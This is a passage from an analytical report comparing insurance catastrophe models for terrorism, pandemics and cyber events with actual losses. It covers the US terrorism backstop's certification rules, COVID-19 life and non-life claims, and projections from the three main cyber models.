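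Gunmen attacked Bondi Beach in Sydney on December 14, 2025. Two days later the Australian government declared the shooting a terrorist incident, which overrode any terrorism exclusions in the affected businesses' policies. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Insurance Catastrophe Resilience Report 2025–26* (2026) counted 38 claims worth A$570,542 by July 2026, with about three-quarters of that amount from businesses. Hailstorms the month before had cost insurers A$2.2 billion, almost 4,000 times as much. The Bondi figure supports the modellers' defence better than the European ones do, because insured losses were tiny even after the government overrode the exclusions.

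A second declaration followed an attempted bombing of a crowd in Perth on January 26, 2026, which caused no injuries or damage (Bolivar, *Brokers face new questions over rarely tested exclusion clause*, 2026). *Crisis Management Teams Navigate Surge in Threats as Terrorism Insurance Prices Fall* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that terrorism insurance in the United States became cheaper in 2025 despite a surge in political violence. The drop in price makes sense if insurers are pricing damage to buildings, but it isn't evidence that people are safer.

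The vendors have changed their event sets since 2017, though apparently not by adding the missing attacks. RMS, now part of Moody's, released a new model in 2022 with more than two million events. Winnan's *Introducing terrorism HD modeling on the Moody's RMS Intelligent Risk Platform* said it covered a wider range of attack methods, but gave a car bomb as its example of a smaller attack. In early 2025, Moody's cited the vehicle attacks in New Orleans and Magdeburg, Germany, in *Capturing the Shifting Threat* as evidence that terrorists were switching weapons, and promised an update for Great Britain to reflect the new threat.

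That update added targets in London, Manchester and Birmingham and lowered the modelled probability of vehicle bombs, according to Fazo's *Elevate your risk management capabilities with new updates to Risk Modeler*. Her summary mentions no new type of attack. If Moody's did not also add vehicle rammings, the model now reflects terrorists' shift away from bombs but omits the rammings they turned to.

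AIR's model, now sold under the name of its owner Verisk, has also remained focused on bombs. After a man blew up a camper van in Nashville in December 2020, Verisk announced that it had improved the model's calculations of blast damage. According to its current documentation, the model covers conventional, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. "Conventional" could include shootings, but outsiders cannot easily check because the technical details are on a website for clients.

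## What have government terrorism backstops paid out?

The American backstop has paid insurers nothing since Congress created it in November 2002. The Treasury must certify an attack before it can pay, and as of late September 2026 it had never certified one, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. Insurers, including captives, earned about $77 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025. They paid none of it to the government for its reinsurance, which is free until an attack happens.

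This record is weaker evidence of low risk than it appears, because an attack must meet several conditions to lead to a federal payment.

### From attack to federal payment

Insurers first pay claims under their ordinary policy terms, then ask the Treasury to reimburse part of the cost. The Treasury secretary can certify an attack only after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The attack must be violent or dangerous, do damage in the United States (with exceptions for some aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions), and be an attempt to coerce the public or the government. It must also cause at least $5 million of property and casualty losses, which include damaged buildings, liability and injured workers but not life or health insurance claims.

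The remaining steps depend on the size of the loss, as Webel explains. The government pays only if certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in a year, an amount called the programme trigger. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance the programme covers, and the Treasury pays 80% of its losses above that. Once total losses reach $100 billion, the government pays nothing more, and neither do insurers that have met their deductibles.

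Suppose a certified truck bombing costs insurers $10 billion. One company with $5 billion of eligible premiums loses $3 billion, and no other insurer exceeds its deductible.

| Step | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Company's loss | 3,000 |
| Deductible (20% of $5 billion) | 1,000 |
| Loss above the deductible | 2,000 |
| Treasury's 80% share | 1,600 |
| Company's 20% share | 400 |
| Company's total cost | 1,400 |
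| Treasury's later surcharge (140% of its payment) | 2,240 |

The surcharge, called recoupment, applies to every commercial policy in the covered lines, even if the policyholder declined terrorism cover. Premiums in those lines came to $327 billion in 2025, so the Treasury could collect the full amount in one year with a surcharge of about 0.7%. It would collect $640 million more than it had paid out, before interest.

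Recoupment protects taxpayers less after a very large attack. It is mandatory only up to an industry-wide amount, which the Treasury set at $58.7 billion for 2026. If insurers bore $40 billion of a $100 billion loss and the government paid $60 billion, the Treasury would have to collect 140% of the $18.7 billion difference between $58.7 billion and $40 billion, or about $26 billion. Unless it chose to collect more, taxpayers would lose almost $34 billion.

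Congress has made the programme less generous over time. In 2003 the deductible was 7%, the federal share was 90% and there was no trigger. The company in the example would have received about $2.4 billion under those rules, about 50% more than it would today.

The deductible also affects who gets paid. In the hypothetical Newark attack that the U.S. Treasury presented to insurers, the government would pay only $281 million of the $1.5 billion loss, and 98% of that payment would go to captives. Large American insurers would receive nothing. Captives earn only about 5% of eligible premiums, but a captive that charges its owner a low premium for a lot of cover has a small deductible. In the much costlier Ashburn scenario, the government would pay $4.8 billion, a third of the total loss, and captives would receive almost half of the government's payment.

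The trigger can leave a small insurer without help even when its own loss is severe. A company with $100 million of premiums has a $20 million deductible. If it lost $150 million in an attack that cost the whole industry $180 million, it would receive nothing.

### What insurers charge

The median price of terrorism cover was more than 7% of a business's property premium in 2003, according to broker data cited by Webel, and later fell to around 3%. About 31% of insurers now add no charge for terrorism when they include it in a broader policy. Insurers also included the cover at no charge before September 11, but now they do so knowingly, and the backstop limits what they could lose.

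Models still affect prices in workers' compensation, where insurers cannot exclude terrorism. The U.S. Treasury says that these rates are based at least partly on modelled attacks. When insurers charged for terrorism risk in 2025, the charge made up 19% of the total premium in the District of Columbia and 0.3% in Vermont. Washington is surely the more likely target, but insurers have had no large terrorism claims since 2001 that they could use to check whether the difference should be so large.

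### Why the Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing

President Obama called the April 2013 bombing an act of terror the day after it happened. The Treasury did not certify it, most likely because the insured losses were too small. The Massachusetts insurance commissioner told Insurance Journal that insurers had received 207 property and casualty claims by January 24, 2014. These would have had to average more than $24,000 to reach the $5 million threshold. The Congressional Research Service later said that losses in the covered lines had not reached it. Health insurance, which presumably paid many of the injured spectators' medical bills, did not count toward the threshold.

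The Treasury never gave this explanation itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that insurers considered the bombing an obvious terrorist attack and complained that the Treasury had not told them whether it was reviewing the event or why it did not certify it. Claims Journal reported that it was also unclear at the time whether the bombing had failed the test of intent.

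The uncertainty mattered because certification can also determine whether an ordinary property policy pays. Some businesses near the finish line had policies that excluded terrorism, but these covered the damage because the Treasury had not certified the bombing, according to Leader's Edge (2020). Certification would have helped insurers with large enough losses, but it could have left these businesses without a payout. It would also have changed how the losses were recorded, since an insurer has little reason to count a bombing claim as a terrorism loss if it pays the claim under a policy that excludes terrorism.

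In 2021 the Treasury clarified which losses it counts. It includes damage that policyholders bear themselves because of deductibles or exclusions when it decides whether an attack is large enough to certify, but not when it decides whether losses have passed the $200 million trigger. An attack with $250 million of losses under the certification measure could therefore still fall short of the trigger.

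### What certification leaves out

GAO counted at least 85 deadly attacks by violent extremists in the United States after September 11, according to Leader's Edge, and attributed 73% to far-right attackers and 27% to Islamists. No attack was certified under the programme in the same period. The programme's rules exclude some attacks and losses at several points.

| Rule | What it keeps out of the record |
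|---|---|
| Attacker must act for a foreign person or interest (until 2007) | Domestic terrorism in the programme's first five years |
| Attacker must intend to coerce the public or government | Violence for personal or unclear motives |
| At least $5 million of property and casualty losses | Attacks that kill people but do little damage |
| Covered lines of commercial insurance only | Claims on life, health, home and commercial vehicle insurance |
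| $200 million trigger, then a deductible for each insurer | Certified attacks that insurers can pay for themselves |

Some thresholds have become harder to meet, but the $5 million minimum for certification has become easier because Congress has never raised it. Adjusted for inflation since 2002, it would be nearly $9 million. Certification also involves judgement, and the secretary's silence after the Boston bombing shows that an attack can go uncertified without officials having examined and rejected it.

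### Britain and Australia

In Britain, payouts can be a poor guide to how many people an attack harmed. The Manchester bomb of 1996 killed nobody but cost insurers far more than the London Bridge attack of 2017, which killed eight people. Most of the losses from the London Bridge attack were of a kind that Pool Re did not yet cover.

Australia's rules make it easier than US rules do for a small attack to be declared a terrorist incident. The Australian government declared one after the Bondi Beach shooting and another after the attempted bombing in Perth. Insured losses from the Bondi Beach shooting were less than A$600,000, too small to qualify for certification in the United States.

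Australia declared two incidents in about two months, while the United States has certified none in 24 years. These counts cannot be used to compare the countries' terrorism risk. An Australian declaration overrides terrorism exclusions, so a business without terrorism cover can claim, whereas American certification can bring an exclusion into force.

### Low risk, strict rules or luck?

The strict rules better explain why no attacks have been certified than why there have been no large federal payments. Most shootings and stabbings do little damage to commercial property, so certifying all 85 deadly attacks would probably have added many events to the record but little to the payments. A bomb like the one in Manchester in 1996 would have easily passed the $5 million test. The Treasury has certified no such bombing in an American business district since 2001, and insurers' losses have been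 far below the $2.1 billion a year that the Congressional Budget Office expected in 2014.

The lack of federal payments adds little to that evidence, because insurers could have paid several hundred million dollars for a bombing without any of them exceeding its deductible. Certification would have left a record of such an attack even if it led to no federal payment.

Luck may also have played a part, since all three bombs that RMS counted as getting past the police failed. If the Times Square car bomb had gone off, it might well have caused enough damage for certification, though probably not enough for a federal payment.

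Federal payments could be zero after a moderate attack, and they could also fall far below the real loss after a catastrophic one. Most property policies exclude nuclear and other unconventional attacks, so the backstop would have few property claims to reimburse after one. The U.S. Treasury cites RMS estimates of up to $625 billion for such an attack, more than six times the programme's cap.

The government might also spend money on terrorism losses outside the programme, and that spending would not appear in the backstop's payments. GAO warned in April 2020 that people might expect the government to help businesses with uninsured losses, or insurers whose losses did not reach the trigger. Congress did something similar when it created a compensation fund for the victims of September 11.

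### The 2026 renewal

The programme will expire on December 31, 2027, unless Congress extends it. The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, to extend it through 2034, according to *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034* (Hemenway, 2026). *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the bill would also tighten certification deadlines. Tighter deadlines would address one of the insurers' complaints about Boston.

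The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that the House and Senate versions differ on "key thresholds". The U.S. Treasury had described the Senate bill, as introduced in April, as an extension with no other changes, so the new thresholds are presumably in the House version. Newsroom America reported on December 7 that the House would vote on terrorism insurance the next day, and labelled the story with the Senate bill's title. If the House was voting on the Senate's text, passing it unchanged would send it to the president.

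A representative of the mutual insurers' trade association told Hemenway that the backstop had supported major construction projects "all at no cost to the taxpayers." Federal payments have cost taxpayers nothing so far, but taxpayers have still carried the risk of an attack too large for mandatory recoupment to cover.

Insurers want an extension well before the deadline because a one-year policy sold during 2027 can run into 2028. One trade group told the Treasury that its members would exclude terrorism from some policies starting after January 1, 2027. Conditional exclusions took effect when the programme lapsed for 12 days at the start of 2015. Webel thinks it possible, "if not likely", that insurers would seek to exclude terrorism again if the law no longer required them to offer it. The industry's capital has roughly doubled since 2002 after inflation, to $1.08 trillion at the end of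 2024, but it must also cover hurricanes, wildfires and every other property and casualty claim.

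## How did pandemic models do when COVID-19 came?

Pandemic modellers had more evidence than terrorism modellers, including usable death counts from the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. When COVID-19 came, the modelled death rates for insured people were about right, and life insurers could pay their claims. But modellers had focused mainly on deaths, and business closures and cancelled events surprised insurers.

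### From infection to life claim

RMS finished a probabilistic influenza model in 2006, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Flu Outbreak Deaths Could Exceed 100 Million* (2006). Swiss Re had its own by 2007. According to Jenkins's *Influenza pandemics* (2007), it simulated many thousands of hypothetical pandemics, taking into account how fast three real pandemics spread, how lethal they were and which ages they killed. It also allowed for medicines, travel restrictions and social distancing.

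AIR's later model worked on similar lines. By 2016 it had a million simulated events over 500,000 simulated years and covered nine pathogens, according to the firm's newsletter, *AIR Currents*. To simulate a repeat of 1918, the firm assumed that each sick person would infect between 1.8 and 2.48 others in a population without immunity, as AIR Worldwide's *What the 1918 Flu Pandemic Can Teach Today's Insurers* (2018) explains. The program then spread the infection using data on air travel and daily commuting. In outline, the rest of the calculation is short:

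Excess deaths = people × share who fall ill × share of the ill who die, for each age group

Extra life claims = excess deaths among insured people × average sum insured

Suppose an insurer covers one million people for $100,000 each. A pandemic that kills an extra 1.5 of every 1,000 of them would cost the insurer $150 million, before subtracting the money it had already set aside for those policies.

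The models were weakest at estimating how often pandemics occur. The CRO Forum, a group of insurers' chief risk officers, conceded in *Influenza pandemics* (2007) that modellers could calibrate only against the last three or four pandemics.

### The 1-in-200-year death rate

Regulators and rating agencies needed a simple figure to test whether an insurer could survive a pandemic. The table gives some of the figures in use, in extra deaths per 1,000 people.

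| Issued by | Severity | Whole population | Insured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| European actuaries' association, 2006 | 1 in 200 years | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Trial of the EU's Solvency II rules, 2007 | 1 in 200 years | – | 1.5 |
| Swiss Re, 2007 | 1 in 200 years, most developed countries | – | 1.0–1.5 |
| Society of Actuaries, 2007 | Similar to 1957 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Society of Actuaries, 2007 | Similar to 1918 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

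Solvency II requires European insurers to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. Its standard formula still included a pandemic shock for life insurers when COVID-19 arrived.

The Society of Actuaries' severe case is more than three times Swiss Re's figure. *Potential Impact of Pandemic Influenza on the U.S. Life Insurance Industry* (Toole, 2007) used official figures that scaled up the deaths of 1918 to the modern US population, without allowing for treatments invented since. Swiss Re expected antibiotics, vaccines and antivirals to prevent many of those deaths. AIR agreed, and estimated that a repeat of 1918 would kill 21 to 33 million people worldwide, nearly 70% fewer per head of population than in 1918.

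### Excess deaths from 2020 to 2022

Insurers and statisticians usually report COVID-19's toll as a percentage above normal deaths, so comparing it with these rates requires a rough conversion to deaths per 1,000 people. About 8.7 of every 1,000 Americans died each year before the pandemic. Society of Actuaries (2021) found 14.9% more deaths than expected in 2020, or about 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000 people. For later years, *Group Life COVID-19 Mortality Survey Report* (Hurley, Krohn and colleagues, 2023) gives quarterly figures for the population. It also includes a survey of insurers with about 90% of the market for group life insurance, which people get through their employers.

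Toole estimated that about 37% of Americans had group life cover. If that was still true, the surveyed companies insured roughly 110 million people.

| Excess deaths per 1,000 | US population | Group life insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 2021 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2022 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Three years | 3.4 | 1.6 |

(The group life figures add up to 1.5 because of rounding.) Excess deaths among insured people stayed below Swiss Re's range in each year but slightly exceeded it over three years. Whether COVID-19 was a 1-in-200-year event for these insurers therefore depends on whether one counts a single year or the whole pandemic. The models did well either way, because with so few past pandemics to base them on, an error of a factor of two would have been unsurprising. However, the comparison covers only one country, and Swiss Re's range was for most of the developed world.

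The models also did well even though RMS and Swiss Re had modelled influenza and COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus. The CRO Forum had warned that the next pandemic might not be influenza. As with the Tohoku earthquake, some event sets did not include the event itself, but the loss was within the range those sets could produce.

AIR's 100-year pandemic scenario matched the outcome less well. It had 22.8 million deaths worldwide, only 293,000 of them American. By late 2023 the official COVID-19 count was more than 6.9 million deaths worldwide and 1.1 million in the United States, so the American share was about 16%, compared with about 1% in the scenario. Greater undercounting in poor countries, which AIR pointed out about earlier outbreaks, explains part of this gap. But AIR's model assumed fewer deaths in places with money, hospitals and stockpiled drugs, and the CRO Forum likewise expected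 rich countries to protect themselves better. The United States had all of these advantages, yet its official death count was almost four times the number in AIR's scenario.

### Life claims in dollars

Before 2020, Fitch, the rating agency Moody's and the Insurance Information Institute had estimated how much a pandemic would add to American life insurance claims. The CRO Forum's paper includes the figures from Fitch and Moody's, and Insurance Journal reported the Institute's.

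| Issued | By | US deaths | Extra US life claims ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Insurance Information Institute | 209,000 or 1.9 million | 31 or 133 |
| 2006 | Fitch | 209,000 | 18 |
| 2007 | Moody's (rating agency) | 0.5 or 2.0 per 1,000 people | 6 or 24 |
| 2007 | Toole | 209,000 or 1.9 million | 2.8 or 64.3, after reserves, reinsurance and tax |
| 2016 | AIR | 293,000 | 33.8 |
| 2018 | AIR, repeat of 1918 | – | 15.3–27.8 |
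| Outcome, 2020–2021 | – | About 880,000 | About 34 above the 2019 level |

US life insurers' payments to beneficiaries rose 15.4% in 2020 and another 10.8% in 2021, to $100 billion, according to their trade association (ACLI, 2022). These figures imply payments of about $78 billion in 2019, so insurers paid $34 billion more over the two pandemic years than they would have at the 2019 level. Some of the increase would have happened anyway as people bought more cover.

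The actual total was almost exactly the loss in AIR's 100-year event, but COVID-19 caused three times as many deaths. AIR's scenario implied $115,000 of life insurance per death, while the real figure was at most about $39,000, so its large errors in deaths and in insurance per death cancelled out. Some of the difference per death may be due to definitions, because AIR called its figure an "insurable" loss, which may include people who could have bought insurance but had not. Fitch's estimate also implied more than twice the real cost per death.

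Life insurers remained solvent, as Toole had concluded they would even in his severe case. Their capital was still more than four times the level at which regulators can take control. Benefits also rose less than in 1918, when they increased 40.9% in a year, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The COVID Connection*.

### Who died, and for how long

Insurers had expected the age of the victims to limit life insurance claims. In March 2020, Moody's *The insurance implications of the coronavirus “catastrophe”* (2020) argued that COVID-19 should add little to term life claims because it killed mostly old people, as long as death rates did not climb among people of working age. Those rates climbed in 2021. WTW's *TOAMS 6 results reveal emerging mortality experience in US individual life insurance* (2026) found that mortality peaked in 2020 among the oldest policyholders but in 2021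 among those under 70. In the third quarter of 2021, group life deaths were 32.8% above normal, compared with 23.3% for the population. *COVID-19 Mortality Surged Among the Young in Third Quarter 2021* (McKinley and Rushing, 2022) reported that COVID-19 was by then the second leading cause of death among insured people under 40.

ThinkAdvisor's *COVID Waves in 2020 Caused Bigger U.S. Death Rate Spike Than 1918* (2022) notes that people with life insurance tend to be richer and healthier than average. Actuaries therefore assumed they would suffer fewer extra deaths. This was true in absolute terms, since the rate of extra deaths among people with group life insurance was about half the general population's over three years. But that was because insured people had a low death rate to begin with, not because their deaths rose by a smaller percentage. White-collar groups had the largest percentage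 rise, 16% from April 2020 to June 2023, compared with 10% for blue-collar groups.

Infection models also omit deaths that a pandemic causes indirectly. From late March to December 2020, American deaths at ages 15 to 34 were 20.2% higher than expected, and COVID-19 explained only 4.2 percentage points of that. The omission hardly mattered for group life insurers as a whole. Over 39 months, COVID-19 added 11.0% to the number of claims and other causes added 1.2%.

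The simulated pandemics were also short. AIR's 100-year event lasted 17 months, with a vaccine after six. Group life insurers recorded excess deaths in all but two of the 33 months from April 2020 to December 2022. A capital test that assumes all the deaths happen in one year is harsher on an insurer than the same number of deaths spread over three years, because over three years the insurer collects more premiums and can raise its prices.

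### What the models left out

Swiss Re and AIR had included travel restrictions and similar measures in their pandemic models, but only as ways to reduce deaths. A non-life specialist at the reinsurer Gen Re wrote in 2020 that the industry had thought of a pandemic mainly as a shock to mortality, with a possible long-term effect on the economy. The specialist wrote that people had reduced deaths by avoiding one another, but had also caused an economic shock "much more severe than expected". The specialist had known that schools and restaurants might close during an outbreak, but had not expected governments to close them everywhere as a precaution.

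When people and governments respond strongly to a pandemic, deaths fall and business losses rise. A model that calculates economic damage from the number of sick and dead can therefore get even the direction of the change wrong. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a pandemic with two million American deaths would reduce output by about 4.25% over the following year. Germany had fewer deaths than its experts first feared, yet forecasters in 2020 expected its economy to shrink by 6.6%.

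Modellers had a precedent in SARS, a respiratory disease that spread through East Asia in 2002 and 2003. It killed 813 people, and the Asian Development Bank warned that the region could lose $28 billion of output. Richter and Wilson (2020) calculate in *Covid-19* that this is about $35 million per death, but they acknowledge that the $28 billion estimate is inflated.

Solvency II had the same gap, according to Gen Re. Its standard formula assumed only a weak link between a pandemic and falling markets, and had no pandemic component for non-life insurance. It required German life insurers to hold roughly €2 billion of capital for pandemic risk, while the German economy was projected to lose €250 billion. Most of that loss was uninsured, so the comparison shows how little of the damage the formula measured and does not indicate how far insurers were from being able to pay.

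Modellers knew that a pandemic could reduce asset values, but they often left this risk unquantified. Toole listed it among the effects he had not estimated. Richter and Wilson say that insurers' own pandemic scenarios had typically predicted larger losses on investments than on claims, and that this proved correct in early 2020. Analysts estimated that market movements lowered European insurers' solvency ratios (capital held divided by capital required) by 16 to 25 percentage points in the first quarter, leaving them at a comfortable 180% to 190%.

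They judge insurers more favourably than Gen Re does, although both describe the damage to the wider economy as a surprise. Their verdict deserves some caution because Wilson worked for an Allianz company, and because the two authors compared events with a generic scenario that they wrote up in 2020, after the pandemic had begun. They also finished before the 2021 deaths among working-age people.

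In 2007, 13 years before COVID-19, the CRO Forum expected property and casualty insurance to add little to the losses from a severe pandemic. It did identify how such claims could arise, noting that officials might close businesses and that some policies covered lost income without requiring physical damage.

Insurers also underestimated their maximum loss from event cancellation. According to Richter and Wilson, they had estimated it by assuming that cancellations would be mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 100 concerts for $10 million each, and each has a 2% chance of cancellation. If the cancellations are independent, the insurer expects to lose $20 million, and the chance of losing $80 million or more is about one in 1,000. But a ban on gatherings cancels all 100 concerts and costs the insurer $1 billion. Allianz's *Covid-19 losses settle, but pandemic effects linger* (2022)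 reported that the pandemic had triggered virtually every film, production and live-event policy in the world. AIR had listed event cancellation among the things its model did not cover, so the model gave no estimate of this loss.

### From over $100 billion to $44 billion

Without a model of non-life losses, brokers and analysts estimated them line by line.

| Issued | By | Insured non-life loss ($ billion) |
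|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Willis Towers Watson | 11 to 140, with a moderate case of 38 |
| April 2020 | Autonomous | 31 to 86 |
| By August 2020 | Berenberg | 50 to 70 |
| By August 2020 | Swiss Re | 50 to 80 |
| August 2020 | Berenberg's count of reported claims | 25 |
| January 2022 | Howden | 44 |

The first two rows come from Richter and Wilson, and the August figures come from Sheehan (2020), *COVID-19 claims far lower than loss estimates so far*. Willis's moderate and severe cases covered only the American and British markets, so its moderate case is close to Howden's total partly by luck. In March 2020, Moody's predicted an insured loss similar to that of a moderate natural catastrophe, which was too low.

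Howden, an insurance broker, called the early projections of $100 billion or more "improbable" when it published its $44 billion figure, Cohn reported for Reuters. Its head of analytics explained that insurers had sold a limited amount of cover for cancelled events and closures by the authorities, and that $40 billion nearly exhausted it. Unlike the estimates for Katrina and Northridge, the highest estimates for COVID-19 fell, because the uncertainty was about what policies covered rather than hidden damage. The upper estimates assumed that courts or legislators would make insurers pay for many more closed businesses than they did.

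Howden ranked COVID-19, at $44 billion, as the third costliest catastrophe for insurers, behind Katrina and September 11. Howden must have adjusted for inflation, since both of those cost insurers less than $44 billion at the time. Allianz repeated the figure in July 2022 but said that important cases were still in court and that new claims could arrive as late as 2023.

### Pandemic bonds

Some insurers had passed their pandemic risk to investors by issuing mortality bonds. Investors receive interest but lose some or all of their money if deaths in named countries rise above a set level. According to the CRO Forum, Swiss Re's first bond raised $400 million in 2003 and would have paid the company if an index of deaths exceeded 130% of its 2002 value. The $155 million Tartan bond of 2006 used only American deaths, with triggers at 110% and 115% of the expected level.

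These bonds expired long before 2020, but they show how much depended on the trigger. American deaths in 2020 and 2021 averaged about 15% above expectations. On Tartan's terms, holders of the riskier notes would have lost money and the other notes would have been on the borderline of a loss, but deaths would have fallen far short of a 130% trigger. The exact result would depend on how the index weighted different ages.

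The World Bank had issued pandemic bonds to get money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. COVID-19 triggered them, according to Richter and Wilson, but critics complained that complicated conditions had delayed the payment. In 2020, the bank dropped its plan for a second issue.

Few businesses had bought their own pandemic cover. A Gen Re author saw very little demand for it and named the Wimbledon tennis championships as one of the rare exceptions. Wimbledon cancelled its 2020 tournament, while the French Open, which had no such cover, only postponed its own. Richter and Wilson suggest the insurance may explain the difference. They worry more about governments, which might keep businesses closed for longer if insurers were paying. Pandemic modellers would then face the same difficulty as terrorism modellers, because selling the insurance would change the risk.

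Price is another obstacle. *Insurability of pandemic risks* used American data from 2020 to price a hypothetical policy for small businesses. It found that insurers would have needed a markup over expected losses as high as the top fifth of markups on natural catastrophe insurance, mainly because so many customers would claim at once.

### How often should a pandemic like this occur?

Estimates of how often to expect a pandemic of COVID-19's scope differ by a factor of ten. Gen Re's author thought one might come every 20 to 50 years, but gave no calculation. *Insurability of pandemic risks* started from an assumed frequency of once a century. Swiss Re's figures would make COVID-19 a 1-in-200-year event if one counts the insured deaths of all three years. Toole cited an average of three influenza pandemics a century, but two of the last century's three were much milder than COVID-19.

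COVID-19's return period depends on which loss is measured. It can be a 200-year event for deaths among insured Americans, less than a 100-year event for reported deaths worldwide, and something different for cancelled concerts. Modellers disagreed even about how often a pandemic like that of 1918 would occur. AIR's 100-year event killed about as many people as the lower end of its range for a repeat of 1918, which suggests a return period of a century or somewhat more. Experts cited by the rating agency Moody's put the return period at 500 years.

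The chance of at least one such pandemic between Swiss Re's 2007 paper and 2020 was 6% if the true return period was 200 years and 23% if it was 50. Anyone who was undecided between the two beforehand should now lean towards 50, though one pandemic cannot settle the question.

### Changes since 2020

In 2013, an article for the Society of Actuaries advised insurers to consider every pathogen that could cause a pandemic, not only influenza. The current documentation for Verisk's model, the successor to AIR's, lists coronaviruses alongside influenza, Ebola's virus family, cholera and plague. Life insurers also now have much better data. WTW's 2026 study, its first to include the pandemic years, separates COVID-19's effect from those of smoking, policy size and other characteristics insurers use to set prices.

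Verisk's summary still describes a model of health and deaths, by age and sex in seven countries, and does not mention non-life losses from closed businesses or cancelled events. Insurers have dealt with that risk mainly by changing their policies, many of which now exclude COVID-19. A model fitted to 2020 claims would therefore probably overstate what insurers would pay if the same shutdown happened again.

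## How have cyber models compared with worms, ransomware and outages?

No cyberattack or computer outage has cost insurers close to the 1-in-200-year losses in commercial cyber models. The most costly, the 2017 NotPetya attack, cost them more than $3 billion, while the models' 1-in-200-year losses for 2024 ranged from $20 billion to $46 billion. A few years without such a loss can't show that these estimates are wrong. The smaller losses since 2017 are better evidence about moderate events, and the models disagree most about those events.

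### Shared software instead of a shared coastline

Cyber modellers group firms by the software and suppliers they share instead of by location. An outage at one cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and storage, can disrupt both a bakery chain in Ohio and a law firm in Madrid. Modellers look for single points of failure, which are suppliers whose breakdown would disrupt many customers at once. *The Art (and Peril) of Modeling Catastrophic Cyber Risk*, from Coalition, a cyber insurer with its own model, argues that these shared dependencies drive the extreme losses. It warns that estimates based on a firm's location or revenue may distort or even inflate those losses.

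The three longest-established commercial models come from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's (the owner of RMS). Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) sorts their most important events into malware, cloud outages and data theft. Malware is any hostile software, including ransomware, which locks a firm's files until it pays. Each event has a footprint, the share of firms it hits. In outline:

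Insured loss = firms that use the failed product × share of them hit × average payment per firm

Suppose 3,000 insured firms use one cloud provider, and each loses $5,000 of profit for every hour it is down. Their policies cover only losses after the first 12 hours, known as the waiting period. A 14-hour outage costs insurers 3,000 × 2 × $5,000, or $30 million, and a 24-hour outage costs them $180 million. The second outage is 71% longer but costs six times as much, so an error in the assumed length can produce a proportionally much larger error in the estimated loss.

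The frequency of cyber attacks is harder to estimate than the size of the losses. Insurers have plenty of claims from attacks on single firms, but very few from attacks that hit thousands of firms at once. Grewal and Cartagena (2024), in *Cyber risk within capital models*, think that the market understands the size of losses fairly well, but that past events are a poor guide to how often attacks will happen and how far they will spread. Modellers fill the gap with expert judgement, which outsiders often cannot inspect.

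A malware catastrophe requires a weakness that many firms share and an attacker who exploits it before they repair it, so estimates of its rate depend on opinions about attackers' skill and motives. Cloud outages have even less precedent. CyberCube's model produces about the same losses for cloud catastrophes as for malware ones, while Moody's produces the lowest cloud losses of the three vendors' models. The vendors agree more closely about data theft, which has happened many times.

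*Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024) describes a malware model built by the insurer Beazley, the broker Gallagher Re and Munich Re. The group declined to set rates for its scenarios, saying that nobody could objectively assign them a probability or estimate one from current data. The model follows an attack through four stages: breaking in, gaining control, spreading and doing damage. A firm that stops the attack partway still pays for the investigation and recovery.

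### Projected extremes since 2017

The table lists some of the largest published projections. The 2017 figure comes from eWeek's *Global Cyber-Attack Could Result in $53B in Losses, Report Finds*, and the January 2019 range comes from Insurance Journal's *Global Malware Attack Could Cost Insurers $27 Billion* (2019). Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* gives the results of Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), which covered the United States.

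| Issued | By | Event | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Lloyd's of London and Cyence | Attack that shuts down a cloud provider | Up to 53, economic |
| January 2019 | Lloyd's and Aon | Worldwide malware attack | 10–27, insured |
| September 2019 | Guy Carpenter and CyberCube | Long outage at a leading cloud provider | 14.3, insured |
| September 2019 | Guy Carpenter and CyberCube | Data theft from a major email provider | 19.1, insured |
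| September 2019 | Guy Carpenter and CyberCube | Large-scale data loss at a cloud provider | 22.2, insured |
| September 2019 | Guy Carpenter and CyberCube | Data loss through a leading operating system | 23.8, insured |
| 2023 | Guy Carpenter, using three models | 200-year loss worldwide | 15.6–33.4, insured |
| 2025 | Guy Carpenter, using three models | 200-year loss worldwide | 20.1–45.6, insured |

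The September 2019 study simulated 23 scenarios for a hypothetical set of policies with $2.6 billion of yearly premiums. It estimated a 100-year loss of $14.6 billion and a 200-year loss of just over $16 billion. It ranked the email theft as the most likely catastrophe, although the theft's $19.1 billion loss exceeded the 200-year figure. Either every scenario was very rare, or $19.1 billion was the cost of a particularly bad theft. Readers who saw only the headline losses could easily have thought them more likely than the study estimated.

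The 200-year loss in that study was more than six times a year's premiums. In the 2025 study, the North American figure was $29.3 billion in CyberCube's model, or 2.8 times premiums. Coalition noticed a similar fall in the ratio between 2019 and 2023 and couldn't tell whether the market or the models had changed. At least part of the fall came from the market, because insurers raised prices steeply in 2021 and 2022, which lowers the ratio even if expected damage stays the same.

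### Three models, one set of policies

For the 2025 study, Guy Carpenter ran all three models on the same estimate of the world's cyber policies, with $16.6 billion of premiums. It also matched the models' settings and policy exclusions as closely as it could.

| | CyberCube | Cyence | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-year loss, world ($ billion) | 24.9 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| 200-year loss, world ($ billion) | 45.6 | 24.1 | 20.1 |
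| 200-year loss as a share of premiums | 275% | 145% | 121% |
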